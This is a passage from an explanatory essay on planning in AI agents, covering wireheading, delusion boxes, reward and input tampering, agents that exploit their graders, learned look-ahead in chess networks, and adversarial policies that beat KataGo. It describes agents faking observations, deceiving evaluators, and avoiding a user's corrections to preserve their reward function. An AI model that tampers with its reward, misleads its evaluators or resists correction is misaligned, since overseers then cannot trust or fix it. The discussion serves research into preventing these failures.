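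Because designers may not be able to write the right utility function, Dewey's agent can hold a pool of candidate functions, each with a probability that depends on what the agent has observed, and score a history by their weighted average. This gives the agent another way to game its score if it can influence the evidence. Suppose the robot isn't sure whether its owner wants a clean floor, which takes an hour of work, or a quiet house, which takes none. It might score well by arranging to hear an instruction to keep quiet. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats shifting the evidence towards an easily satisfied utility function as a separate problem from faking observations to satisfy a function directly.

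Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau used a thought experiment about a "delusion box" to show how general the problem of faked observations is. Hibbard (2011) recounts it in *Model-based Utility Functions*. The box sits between the agent and the world and can turn any observation into any other. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and arrive as part of the observations. Let *p* be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and *r* the average reward it can earn without the box. Using the box is worth at least *p*, because a working box delivers a reward of 1 every time. Not using it is worth at most *rp* + (1 − *p*). The box is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is greater than 1/(2 − *r*). If the agent could earn an average of 0.9 without the box, *p* would have to be above about 0.91, and the agent can become almost certain that the box exists by exploring.

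Ring and Orseau argued that an agent pursuing a goal defined by its observations would also use the box, as would an agent that gets its utility from predicting its next observation correctly. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau found that an agent built to seek knowledge would not consistently choose the box, but its utility function is too specialised to help with most tasks.

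### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard's remedy was to compute utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. He uses his dogs as an example. He can't see them, but he is confident they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. He cares about their happiness and judges it from his mental model of them, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would make the model wrong.

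The agent first learns a model *q* from its history *h* of actions and observations. The model contains hidden variables, such as the state of a floor that the agent can't see directly. For each possible course *z* of these variables, the model gives a probability, and the utility function gives a score. The utility of the history is the average score, weighted by probability:

*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*(*h*, *z*)

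In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, a variable in the world is either true or false. It keeps its value for four time steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent can observe the variable, but it can also overwrite its own observation with any value. At each step it guesses the variable's next value and scores 1 if the guess is right.

An agent that keeps watching knows the variable on three steps out of four and has an even chance of guessing it on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it has a reason to keep watching. An agent rewarded for matching the *observation* could overwrite every observation to agree with its guess, and would average 1.

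The scheme works only if the agent can learn that the variable and the observation are distinct. In Hibbard's example, the agent learns this by overwriting the observation for a step or two and then stopping. The old value comes back, so something other than the observation must have stored it. Planner C never had this experience with its sensor.

Hibbard gives two examples but no general theorem, and acknowledges their limits. The agent avoids delusion because it needs new information to score well, but in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from continuing to observe. Hibbard also proves that such an agent will not replace its own utility function, because it judges every replacement by its current one. The proof assumes, among other things, that nothing in the environment can read or change the agent's program.

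The greater difficulty is that designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They can't refer to a variable that doesn't exist yet, so they describe it, and the agent looks for a match in its model. Hibbard accepts that the agent may find no match, but it may also find the wrong one. If the cleaning robot's model uses a single variable for both the sensor report and the state of the floor, the robot will match "cleanliness" to that variable, and a robot designed as planner B will cover its sensor. Its designers would have to fix both the model and the connection between the utility function and the model.

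*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* also warns that basing utility on the state of the world doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid self-delusion, because some utility functions directly reward it. For instance, a function that gives points for the state "the sensor reads 12" is based on the state of the world, but an agent can satisfy it by covering the sensor.

### Tampering with the function or with its input

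Everitt and colleagues sorted these proposals by which part of the reward process each one protects. An agent tampers with the *reward function* if it improperly changes the program that computes the reward, or the human feedback used to train that program. It tampers with the function's *input* if it feeds the program false information. For example, a self-driving car might use a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. Rewriting the reward program is the first kind, and covering the dirt sensor is the second. Neither kind includes ordinary loopholes, where the agent finds a situation that the designers mistakenly gave a high reward.

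They draw a diagram of causes and effects, with arrows leading from the agent's actions through the state of the world to its reward. If no path of arrows leads from an action to the reward function and on to the reward, the agent cannot raise its reward by changing the function, so it has no incentive to tamper, however capable it becomes. If there is such a path, the agent may still have no incentive, so a diagram cannot prove that an incentive exists.

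A small grid world illustrates the problem. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. A user corrects the reward function if the agent walks past them. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

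To remedy this, Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007 that the agent judge future states by its current reward function. Let *R*(*S*ₜ; *Θ*ₜ) be the reward for state *S* at time *t* under the function in force at that time. An ordinary agent maximises the sum of these rewards. An agent planning at time *k* by Schmidhuber's rule maximises the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; *Θ*ₖ), so changing the function later can't add to the score directly. Dewey's agent avoids rewriting its reward program in the same way.

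The behavior of such an agent also depends on how it predicts its own later actions. If it takes into account that a new reward function would change what it does, it has a reason to preserve the old one. In the grid world, it then avoids both the tiles and the user and keeps collecting rocks. This avoids wireheading but prevents the user from correcting the agent. Alternatively, the agent can plan as if its current reward function would determine all its later actions, even though this may be false. It then has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds.

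Everitt and colleagues think the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. Designers may also make this choice unintentionally when they pick a learning algorithm. Some versions of SARSA, which learns the value of the actions the agent will actually take, may lead the agent to preserve its reward function. Q-learning, which learns the value of the best action whether or not the agent will take it, may lead the agent to ignore changes to the function.

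These results also depend on the reward function being private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, an agent might change its own to convince them that it will cooperate.

Other designs let the agent plan for corrections without trying to steer them. In *direct learning*, the agent treats the user's actions as evidence about the reward function the user has in mind. It has no incentive to make this evidence misleading, but it may have an incentive to gather more, perhaps by interrogating the user. Its designers must also specify how the user's behaviour relates to the user's wishes, and the agent can't check this from its data because it never observes the wishes. Another design uses the reward function that the user *would have* given the agent if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. Its designers don't have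 to specify how behaviour relates to wishes, but the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy.

None of these measures protects the input. In a second grid world, the agent can see only four tiles and can add fake diamonds to its view. A reward maximiser covers its whole view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area. To address this, Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea and base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. The agent's view was accurate at the start and it can remove the fakes, so it is useful for its model to track where the real diamonds are.

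The reward function then has to read those beliefs correctly. Suppose the model represents 90 per cent confidence that the floor is clean as the pair (0.9, 0.1), but after further training represents it as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would reward the robot for believing that the floor is dirty.

How much a planner gains by faking an input also depends on what else it uses that input for. A robot that steers by its dirt sensor would have trouble finding its way with a cloth over it, but it could cover a separate sensor used only for the reward and still steer.

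Everitt and colleagues conclude that under reasonable assumptions a combination of these designs has no incentive for either kind of tampering. Their work is theoretical and leaves open how to specify a good reward. It also does not help planner C, because the diagrams show the real causes and effects, while planner C's model contains an extra arrow from the sensor report to the floor. A robot with no real incentive to cover its sensor can still do so because it predicts the effect wrongly.

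### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

Alex Turner makes a more basic objection in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*. Many proposals for safe AI combine an actor that suggests plans with a grader that evaluates them, and train the actor to find plans that the grader rates as highly as possible. Turner argues that if this training succeeds, the actor will also search for the grader's mistakes, because a worthless plan that wrongly gets an enormous rating meets the actor's objective better than a good plan with an accurate rating.

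The actor doesn't need to interfere with any equipment to do this. Even if the grader were defined as the verdict Albert Einstein would reach after long thought, the actor would still favour a plan that would mislead Einstein. Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child cares about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, and so has a reason to deceive her, while the other cares about working hard.

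In the discussion of *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner says that aiming an agent at a grader's output creates an unnecessary and extremely hard problem, because the grader must then be reliable for every plan the agent might find. The number of plans grows exponentially with their length. Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand an actor as intelligent as itself. He doesn't object to planning itself, which he says designers neither can nor need to avoid.

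Whether this applies to planner B depends on what its search aims for. Suppose the robot can also wash the floor with an untried solvent. Its model forecasts a cleanliness of 15, but its records show that its forecasts for untried methods average 8 points too high. If the robot aims for the plan with the highest forecast, it uses the solvent. If it aims for a clean floor, it treats the forecast as evidence, lowers it to 7, and cleans in the usual way for a cleanliness of 10. One participant in the debate similarly said that an actor that aims for good *real* outcomes can reflect on its predictions and avoid plans that would fool it, but that it is then no longer trying to get the highest rating from its grader.

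One commenter agreed that an agent searching a large space of plans will tend to choose plans that its evaluator overrates, but rejected the conclusion that designers should avoid such agents, because the alternative has a similar weakness. Someone has to teach the second child to value hard work, and this can go slightly wrong. The child may come to value difficulty instead, and enrol in harder and harder courses while getting worse and worse marks. Similarly, trainers who want an AI to value diamonds might once reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, mistaking them for real ones. The AI may then pursue pictures just as effectively. The commenter added that a grader can make mistakes as long as the agent can't find them.

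Turner answered that errors in a grader are more dangerous than errors in an agent's values. He argued that an agent's values guide its search, but the agent doesn't search for plans that score highly on them, so a small flaw in a value may have only a small effect. A grader that hugely overestimates a single plan, however, can ruin everything if the actor finds that plan. The commenter replied that valuing pictures of diamonds is not a small flaw, and that this value would guide the search just as strongly.

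Another participant thought Turner and the commenter were partly answering different questions. Turner was asking how an agent's thinking should work, and the commenter was asking how training could produce the intended kind of thinking. Training can go wrong for either design, but only an agent that aims at a grader's output also has the problem of searching for the grader's mistakes. The commenter still wasn't persuaded, because two small problems may be easier to solve than one large one.

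They also disagreed about whether an agent with values of its own would escape the problem. The commenter imagined an AI that values diamonds and finds a way to make them that uses less energy but adds some impurities. To decide whether the results still count as diamonds, the AI has to examine its own concept of a diamond. The more it wants to save energy, the more its search for improvements will test the limits of that concept, much as an actor tests a grader.

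Turner's alternative is an agent with many separate values, each of which influences decisions in the situations that activate it. In his example, the child who cares about working hard hears friends talking about a video game before school and predicts that listening will be distracting later in the maths lesson. That prediction prompts the child to look for a way out, and the child leaves to ask another pupil about a homework problem. The child never searches for the plan that would get the highest rating for hard work. Turner calls the story speculative, and it describes a possible way of thinking rather than a tested design.

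By the definition used here, the child still plans internally if it compares staying with leaving. Turner's proposal is therefore compatible with Demski's guess that a capable controller contains a selection process, but under the proposal that process considers far fewer plans. The commenter doubted that considering only two or three plans is safer in itself, because something must have selected those few from all the possible ones. If a network trained on sensor reports generates the cleaning robot's only two plans, one of them may well be to cover the sensor.

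## Chess and Go programs with and without search

Chess and Go offer a good test of Demski's guess because people have built strong players of both games that work very differently inside.

The strongest chess programs search while they play. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Elo ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero as of 19 April 2026. A lead of 200 Elo points means an expected score of about 76 per cent. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which works through the tree of moves and replies and skips branches that can't change the result. Leela, an open-source program, follows the design of AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017.

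### Tree search guided by a network

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how this design works in Leela. A neural network takes a position and produces two outputs. Its policy head gives each legal move a probability, and its value head predicts the result of the game. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both. It starts from the current position and walks down the tree of possible continuations, at each step taking the move with the highest value of

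*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through the move, *P* is the policy head's probability for the move, *n* is the number of times the search has tried the move, *N* is the number of times it has visited the position, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 1.5 and *N* is 100. The search has tried a popular move 70 times, with a *P* of 0.6 and a *Q* of 0.50, and an unusual move 9 times, with a *P* of 0.1 and a *Q* of 0.55. The formula gives 0.63 for the popular move and 0.70 for the unusual one, so the search tries the unusual move next.

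When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the value head estimates the result from there, and the program includes this estimate in the averages of all the moves that led to it. After hundreds or thousands of these walks, the program plays the move with the most visits.

AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the policy head to match the share of search visits each move received, and the value head to match the result of the game. The network stores some of what the search found, and the next search uses the improved network.

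All four parts of a planner are easy to find in this design. The policy head largely determines which candidates the search considers, the rules serve as the model, the value head scores positions, and the search compares candidates by visit count. Programmers specify the rules and the score of a finished game exactly, but a search that starts mid-game seldom reaches the end, so it relies mostly on the value head's estimates. Manheim therefore observed that failures in such a program come almost entirely from the training that produced its evaluation, unless the rules were miscoded.

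The policy head can also give a winning move such a low probability that the search hardly tries it. More search eventually corrects this, because the bonus for a neglected move grows with *N*. A wrong value is harder to correct, because the search has to go far enough past the misjudged position to expose the mistake.

AlphaZero's designers argued that averaging the network's evaluations over many positions gives some protection against its errors, because they tend to cancel. In an alpha-beta search, the score of a single position can pass all the way up the tree, so one large error may decide the move. But averaging cancels errors only if they differ between positions, and an opponent may be able to steer the game towards positions where the network makes the same error every time.

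### Searching without the rules

MuZero, which DeepMind described in full in 2020, runs much the same search as AlphaZero but without knowing the rules. It learns three functions. The first turns the current position into a list of numbers, the second takes such a list and a move and returns a new list, and the third uses any such list to predict the best move and the result. MuZero played chess, shogi and Go about as well as AlphaZero, and also learned Atari games.

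MuZero gets a list of legal moves only for the current position. Deeper in its search tree, it may explore illegal moves or play on after checkmate, and it depends on its training to give these continuations sensible values. Errors can therefore come from its learned model as well as from its evaluation.

If MuZero overrates a line of play, an engineer may also be unable to tell whether it predicted the wrong position or misjudged the right one. Training requires MuZero's lists of numbers to lead to good predictions of values, moves and rewards, but not to describe a board. An engineer could check the cleaning robot's model to see whether the floor under a covered sensor is clean, but MuZero's model has no board to inspect.

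### Direct and amortised optimisation

Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay that Beren Millidge wrote in 2022, separates two ways of arriving at a good move. A direct optimiser works out the best response to each situation as it comes up, and tree search is the standard example. An amortised optimiser learns from a large set of situations and good solutions, and then maps each new situation to an answer in one cheap step. (Manheim's "direct solution", by formula, is something else.)

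Direct and amortised optimisers should fail differently. Given enough computing time, a direct optimiser can find moves, good or bad, that are unlike any it has played before. More computing only brings an amortised optimiser closer to what its examples imply, so its behaviour should stay near them. The main danger is that it generalises from them wrongly. AlphaZero combines the two, with an amortised network guiding a direct search. Millidge thought advanced AI would probably also be a hybrid, mostly amortised, but was highly uncertain.

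The essay also restates the question of mesa-optimizers as whether training an amortised optimiser can produce a direct optimiser inside it. Millidge expected this to be difficult in the networks of the time, because search needs repetition and branching, but those networks pass their input through a fixed number of layers.

### Grandmaster chess without explicit search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well amortisation can work in chess. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days. They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, with up to 270 million parameters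 to predict these estimates. To play, the model predicts a value for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest value.

The researchers ran a tournament between this program, Stockfish, and versions of AlphaZero and Leela with and without search. They also tested each program on 10,000 puzzles.

| Program | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |
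| AlphaZero, policy head only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value head only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy head only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value head only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | 2711 | 99.8% |

The transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It can't have memorised the answers, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data and almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. So strong play doesn't prove that a program is running an explicit search.

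The transformer did much worse against other programs, with a Lichess rating of 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: people tend to resign lost games while programs don't, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

Search still gave a large advantage. Stockfish was rated 412 Elo points above the transformer that had learned from it, so by the usual Elo formula the transformer would be expected to score about 9 per cent in a match between them. Search raised AlphaZero's rating by 693 points over its policy head alone, and Leela's by 566. Larger transformers played better than smaller ones, but Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether still larger ones would close the gap.

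Whether the transformer plans internally depends on the version. The main version is a borderline case because it compares moves by values learned in training. A second version predicts the value of a position. It uses the rules to work out the position after each legal move, then picks the move that leads to the position with the lowest predicted value for the opponent. By the definition used here, this is internal planning one step ahead. A third version copies Stockfish's preferred move without comparing outcomes. In small models, the main version solved the most puzzles and the copying version the fewest, largely because the main version had far more training data.

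The transformer can fail to finish games that it is almost certain to win. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves instead of a score, and the researchers recorded every forced mate as a 100 per cent chance of winning, so a mate in three and a mate in five look equally good. The transformer also has no record of its earlier moves, so it may switch between winning plans and keep delaying the mate until it makes a mistake. Each prediction can be correct and the transformer can still fail to win, because the score doesn't measure progress towards checkmate. To fix this, the researchers had Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five moves all scored above 99 per cent, so the games on Lichess included a little search.

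### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

A program without an explicit search might still run something like a search inside its network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for this in Leela's policy network, with the tree search switched off. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads move information between squares.

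The study used 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version of it does not. Each puzzle has one best line: the player's move, the opponent's reply, the player's follow-up and sometimes more moves. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the follow-up before it chooses the first move.

They tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that altered the best move. They ran the network on both boards, then copied the activations for one square from the altered board into the run on the original. If the network's choice changes, that square held information the choice depended on. Patching the square where the follow-up move would land, in one of the later layers, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect among the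 61 squares with no special role averaged 0.55, enough to lower the same 50 per cent only to 37 per cent.

One attention head often carried information from the follow-up's square back to the first move's square. The researchers set that connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, a bigger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. When the researchers stopped the heads for the follow-up's piece from passing on what that piece would do from its new square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested.

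A probe is a simple classifier that reads the network's activations. One probe identified where the follow-up move would land with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, but the patching experiments show that the network does use the information about where the follow-up move will land.

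These are hard tactical puzzles, and in most of them the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to. The effects were weaker in other puzzles, and the experiments don't show that the network looks ahead in quiet positions.

### One line or several

Internal planning requires comparing different lines of play, so looking ahead along a single line does not qualify. A network could recognise a promising sacrifice, follow it to checkmate and play it without considering any alternative. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether Leela compares different lines.

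Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles where the network was roughly evenly split between two good lines. Patching the follow-up square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as one would expect if the network weighs the two lines by where they lead. Cruz also found traces of the player's moves up to the seventh half-move, counting both sides' moves, though the traces were faint by then. The same attention head mattered at several of these distances, but its importance varied greatly with the pattern of captures. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether the network is truly planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

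*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) traced the internal features that contribute to each candidate move in a newer Leela network. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel. This fits a network that assesses several moves at once, but rules of thumb could also do that without predicting anything. Cruz's experiment is better evidence for planning because changing something later in one line of play altered the network's choice between first moves.

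Together these results make it fairly likely that Leela's network does some internal planning in sharp positions, within the few steps its layers allow. Nobody programmed the network to search, though its training rewarded matching the results of a search. These results give some support to Demski's guess, and are a reason not to assume that a single pass through a network can't contain a selection process.

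### Right answers that the network discards

Sandmann and colleagues found that look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. They read off the move that each layer's activations would produce if the later layers added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the correct move first, but the network's final output was a different move. The look-ahead appeared to work normally in these puzzles. Patching the follow-up square still had an outsized effect, and a probe could identify the follow-up with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that the network solved.

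The network lost these solutions because its last layers shift towards safe moves, while 87.3 per cent of these puzzles call for a sacrifice. The researchers adjusted the activations in a late layer to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions. On a general set of puzzles, the change raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, although the network then failed some puzzles it had solved before.

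The training objective did not cause these failures. When run on the lost puzzles, Leela's training search gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average, so training would have reinforced the right answer if these positions had come up. A preference for safety that works well in ordinary games had carried over to positions where it is wrong. An engineer who found the look-ahead circuit and confirmed that it was accurate would still have predicted the wrong move.

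Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in which White can checkmate in one move. The network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. They traced the mistake to features that put too much weight on the defensive role of one of White's pawns.

An outer search can correct such errors. In 97 per cent of the lost puzzles, Leela's value head gave a higher value to the position after the correct move than to the one after the policy head's move. Trying both moves and comparing these values would have been enough to choose the correct one. Sandmann and colleagues found that the full engine recovers the solutions if it searches long enough, but it needs more search than it would without the last layer.

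### The opponents that beat KataGo

In the robot experiments, the planner's own search found the errors in its scores, but in a game an opponent can search for them too. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues searched for such errors in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which has a design similar to AlphaZero's.

An adversary learned by playing repeatedly against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. Like KataGo, it used tree search, but it predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network. It could run that network on any position but could not see its weights. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

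| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% of 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any human player, and ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. The adversary loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

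The attack on KataGo is an example of adversarial Goodhart. KataGo chooses moves by their predicted chance of winning, which is a good proxy for winning until an opponent trains to find positions where the prediction is wrong. Averaging over the search tree gives little protection, probably because the network makes the same mistake about the ring in nearly every position the search visits. More search helped KataGo because it sometimes reaches the capture in time, but even a very large amount did not stop the attack from working.

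People can exploit the error too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits. After further training, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

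Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks, along with two other defences. For one, they ran nine rounds of training an adversary to find an attack and then training KataGo against that attack. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, because some people suspected that the convolutional design caused the error. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

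| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries still captured rings. Another adversary used a different attack against the December 2023 network. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then stops KataGo from recovering. This adversary won 91 per cent of its games at 512 visits but did less well against deeper search.

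The defences did increase the computing needed for a successful attack. One adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the nine-round version of KataGo, won 81 per cent of its games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Training also worked well against any fixed attack, but it failed to teach KataGo the general idea of a vulnerable ring, which amateurs learn easily. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might work, as might a program that keeps learning while opponents look for weaknesses.

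The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so we don't know how well KataGo resists adversaries today. Up to that point, every defence had lost to an adversary trained specifically against it.

### When deeper search makes decisions worse

Searching more never made KataGo easier to beat overall, but in some simple games, looking further ahead leads to worse decisions. The computer scientists Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently showed this around 1980, and it is known as game-tree pathology.

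Suppose every position offers two moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Assume that 61.8 per cent of positions, scattered at random, are won. This proportion stays the same from one level of the tree to the next, because 1 − 0.618² = 0.618. An evaluator misjudges 5 per cent of positions, and its errors are independent.

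| Half-moves searched before evaluating | Positions misjudged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 7.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% |
| 6 | 14.9% |

The search passes scores back up the tree correctly, but a lost position appears won if the evaluator misjudges either of the two positions it leads to, so one step of search almost doubles the chance of that error. The same step makes it less likely that a won position appears lost, but not by enough to compensate.

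This problem mostly doesn't arise in chess and Go because the example's assumptions don't hold there. Neighbouring positions tend to have similar values, so a good position usually has several good continuations, and misjudging one rarely changes the overall evaluation. Some lines also end early in checkmate or a decisive capture, where the evaluation is exact or nearly so. But in 2010 Nau and several colleagues found positions in two chess endgames and in the board game kalah where looking further ahead led to worse moves.

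KataGo's adversary may have had a related problem. It played best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and Wang and colleagues report that more search didn't help and may have hurt. Its search predicted KataGo's moves from KataGo's network alone, but KataGo was also searching in those games. The adversary had the exact rules of Go, but its forecasts also depended on this model of its opponent, and a longer search relies on that model for more moves in a row.

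## Recurrent agents trained without a built-in model

AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of the game and a search, and Leela's network learned partly by copying the results of a search. Model-free reinforcement learning uses only a network and a reward, so if the resulting agent plans, it does so without built-in rules, a programmed search or search results to copy.

Recurrent networks are a natural place to look for internal planning because they carry some of their activations from one time step to the next. This memory could hold a plan that the agent improves over time, or only a record of what has happened so far. An observer may be unable to tell which from the agent's behaviour.

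### The two-step task

Neuroscientists have had the same difficulty with people and rats. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task to separate planning from habit. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) uses a simplified version. The player chooses action A or action B. Action A leads to state *a* 80 per cent of the time and to state *b* otherwise, and action B does the reverse. One state gives a reward with a probability of 0.8 and the other with a probability of 0.2, and these probabilities occasionally swap without warning.

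Suppose the player chooses A, lands in *b* by the rare route and gets a reward. A learner without a model credits the action it took. If it valued both actions at 0.5 and moves its estimates halfway towards each result, A is now worth 0.75 and it chooses A again. A learner with a model credits the state instead, so *b* is now worth 0.75 and *a* is still worth 0.5. It then works out where each action would probably lead:

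- A: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55
- B: 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70

The learner switches to B. This is internal planning, because the learner compares two actions by their predicted outcomes. The sign of such planning is that, after a reward, the learner repeats its choice if the transition was common but changes it if the transition was rare. People and rodents typically show this pattern.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) gave the task to a recurrent network with 48 memory units, as part of their work on a theory of how the brain's prefrontal cortex learns. At each step the network received its current observation, last action and last reward. They trained it by model-free reinforcement learning over many episodes and then froze its weights, so anything it learned during a test had to be stored in its activations.

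They call this meta-reinforcement learning, because a slow learning process that changes the weights produces a fast one that runs without changing them. Their simplest demonstration used two slot machines with unknown odds. With its weights frozen, the trained network tried both machines and settled on the better one about as efficiently as standard algorithms for the problem. If the two machines' odds had always added up to 1 during training, the network used this to find the better machine sooner. In another task, it learned faster when the odds changed often. Its learning rates were thousands of times higher than that of the algorithm that had trained it.

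In the two-step task, the frozen network showed the pattern expected of a planner. In the network the researchers examined, the prediction errors, roughly the gaps between the reward it expected and what it then found, closely followed those of a model-based learner (*r*² = 0.89) and had practically no relation to those of a model-free one. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that model-based learning in the brain might come from model-free training.

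### Habits that look like planning

Akam and colleagues had shown three years earlier that this signature can be misleading, because even a simple model-free learner produces it in their version of the task. Rewards after common transitions come mostly when the learner has chosen the right action, which it does mostly when it already strongly prefers that action. It is therefore likely to repeat its choice after such a reward, even if it knows nothing about transitions. Adding a term to the analysis removes this statistical effect.

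Learners that use more information than the experimenter expected pose a harder problem. One such learner stores a table of four rules. It chooses A after a reward in *a* or no reward in *b*, and B after no reward in *a* or a reward in *b*. These rules require no predictions, yet they make the learner switch after a rewarded rare transition. They use only the previous trial, so an analysis of earlier trials can reveal this strategy. Wang and colleagues ran such an analysis and found that their network's choices, like those of rats, depended on several past trials.

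That analysis doesn't expose a learner that uses its rewards to infer which state is currently more likely to be rewarded. Suppose the learner starts with even odds. A reward in *b* is four times as likely if *b* is the good state, so one reward there raises its confidence in *b* to 80 per cent, and a second raises it to about 94 per cent. It then applies a fixed rule, such as "if *b* is good, choose B". Akam and colleagues call this the latent-state strategy. It doesn't predict what A or B would do, so it resembles the missile that uses a model to estimate where its target is but steers by formula.

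The latent-state strategy also earns about as much reward as planning. In the simplified task, with the best settings for each, the planner got a reward on 64.9 per cent of trials, the latent-state learner on about as many, and the simple model-free learner on 59.4 per cent. In Daw's original task, where the odds drift slowly and rare transitions happen 30 per cent of the time, the planner got 55.7 per cent and the model-free learner 55.8. Training that measures only reward therefore does not favour planning over the latent-state strategy in the simplified task, or over simple model-free learning in the original.

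The strategies do differ in their choices on each trial. In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) fitted several kinds of strategy to recurrent networks trained on the task. Both planning and latent-state strategies did well overall, but only the latent-state strategy matched the networks' probabilities on individual trials, and the match improved the longer the networks trained.

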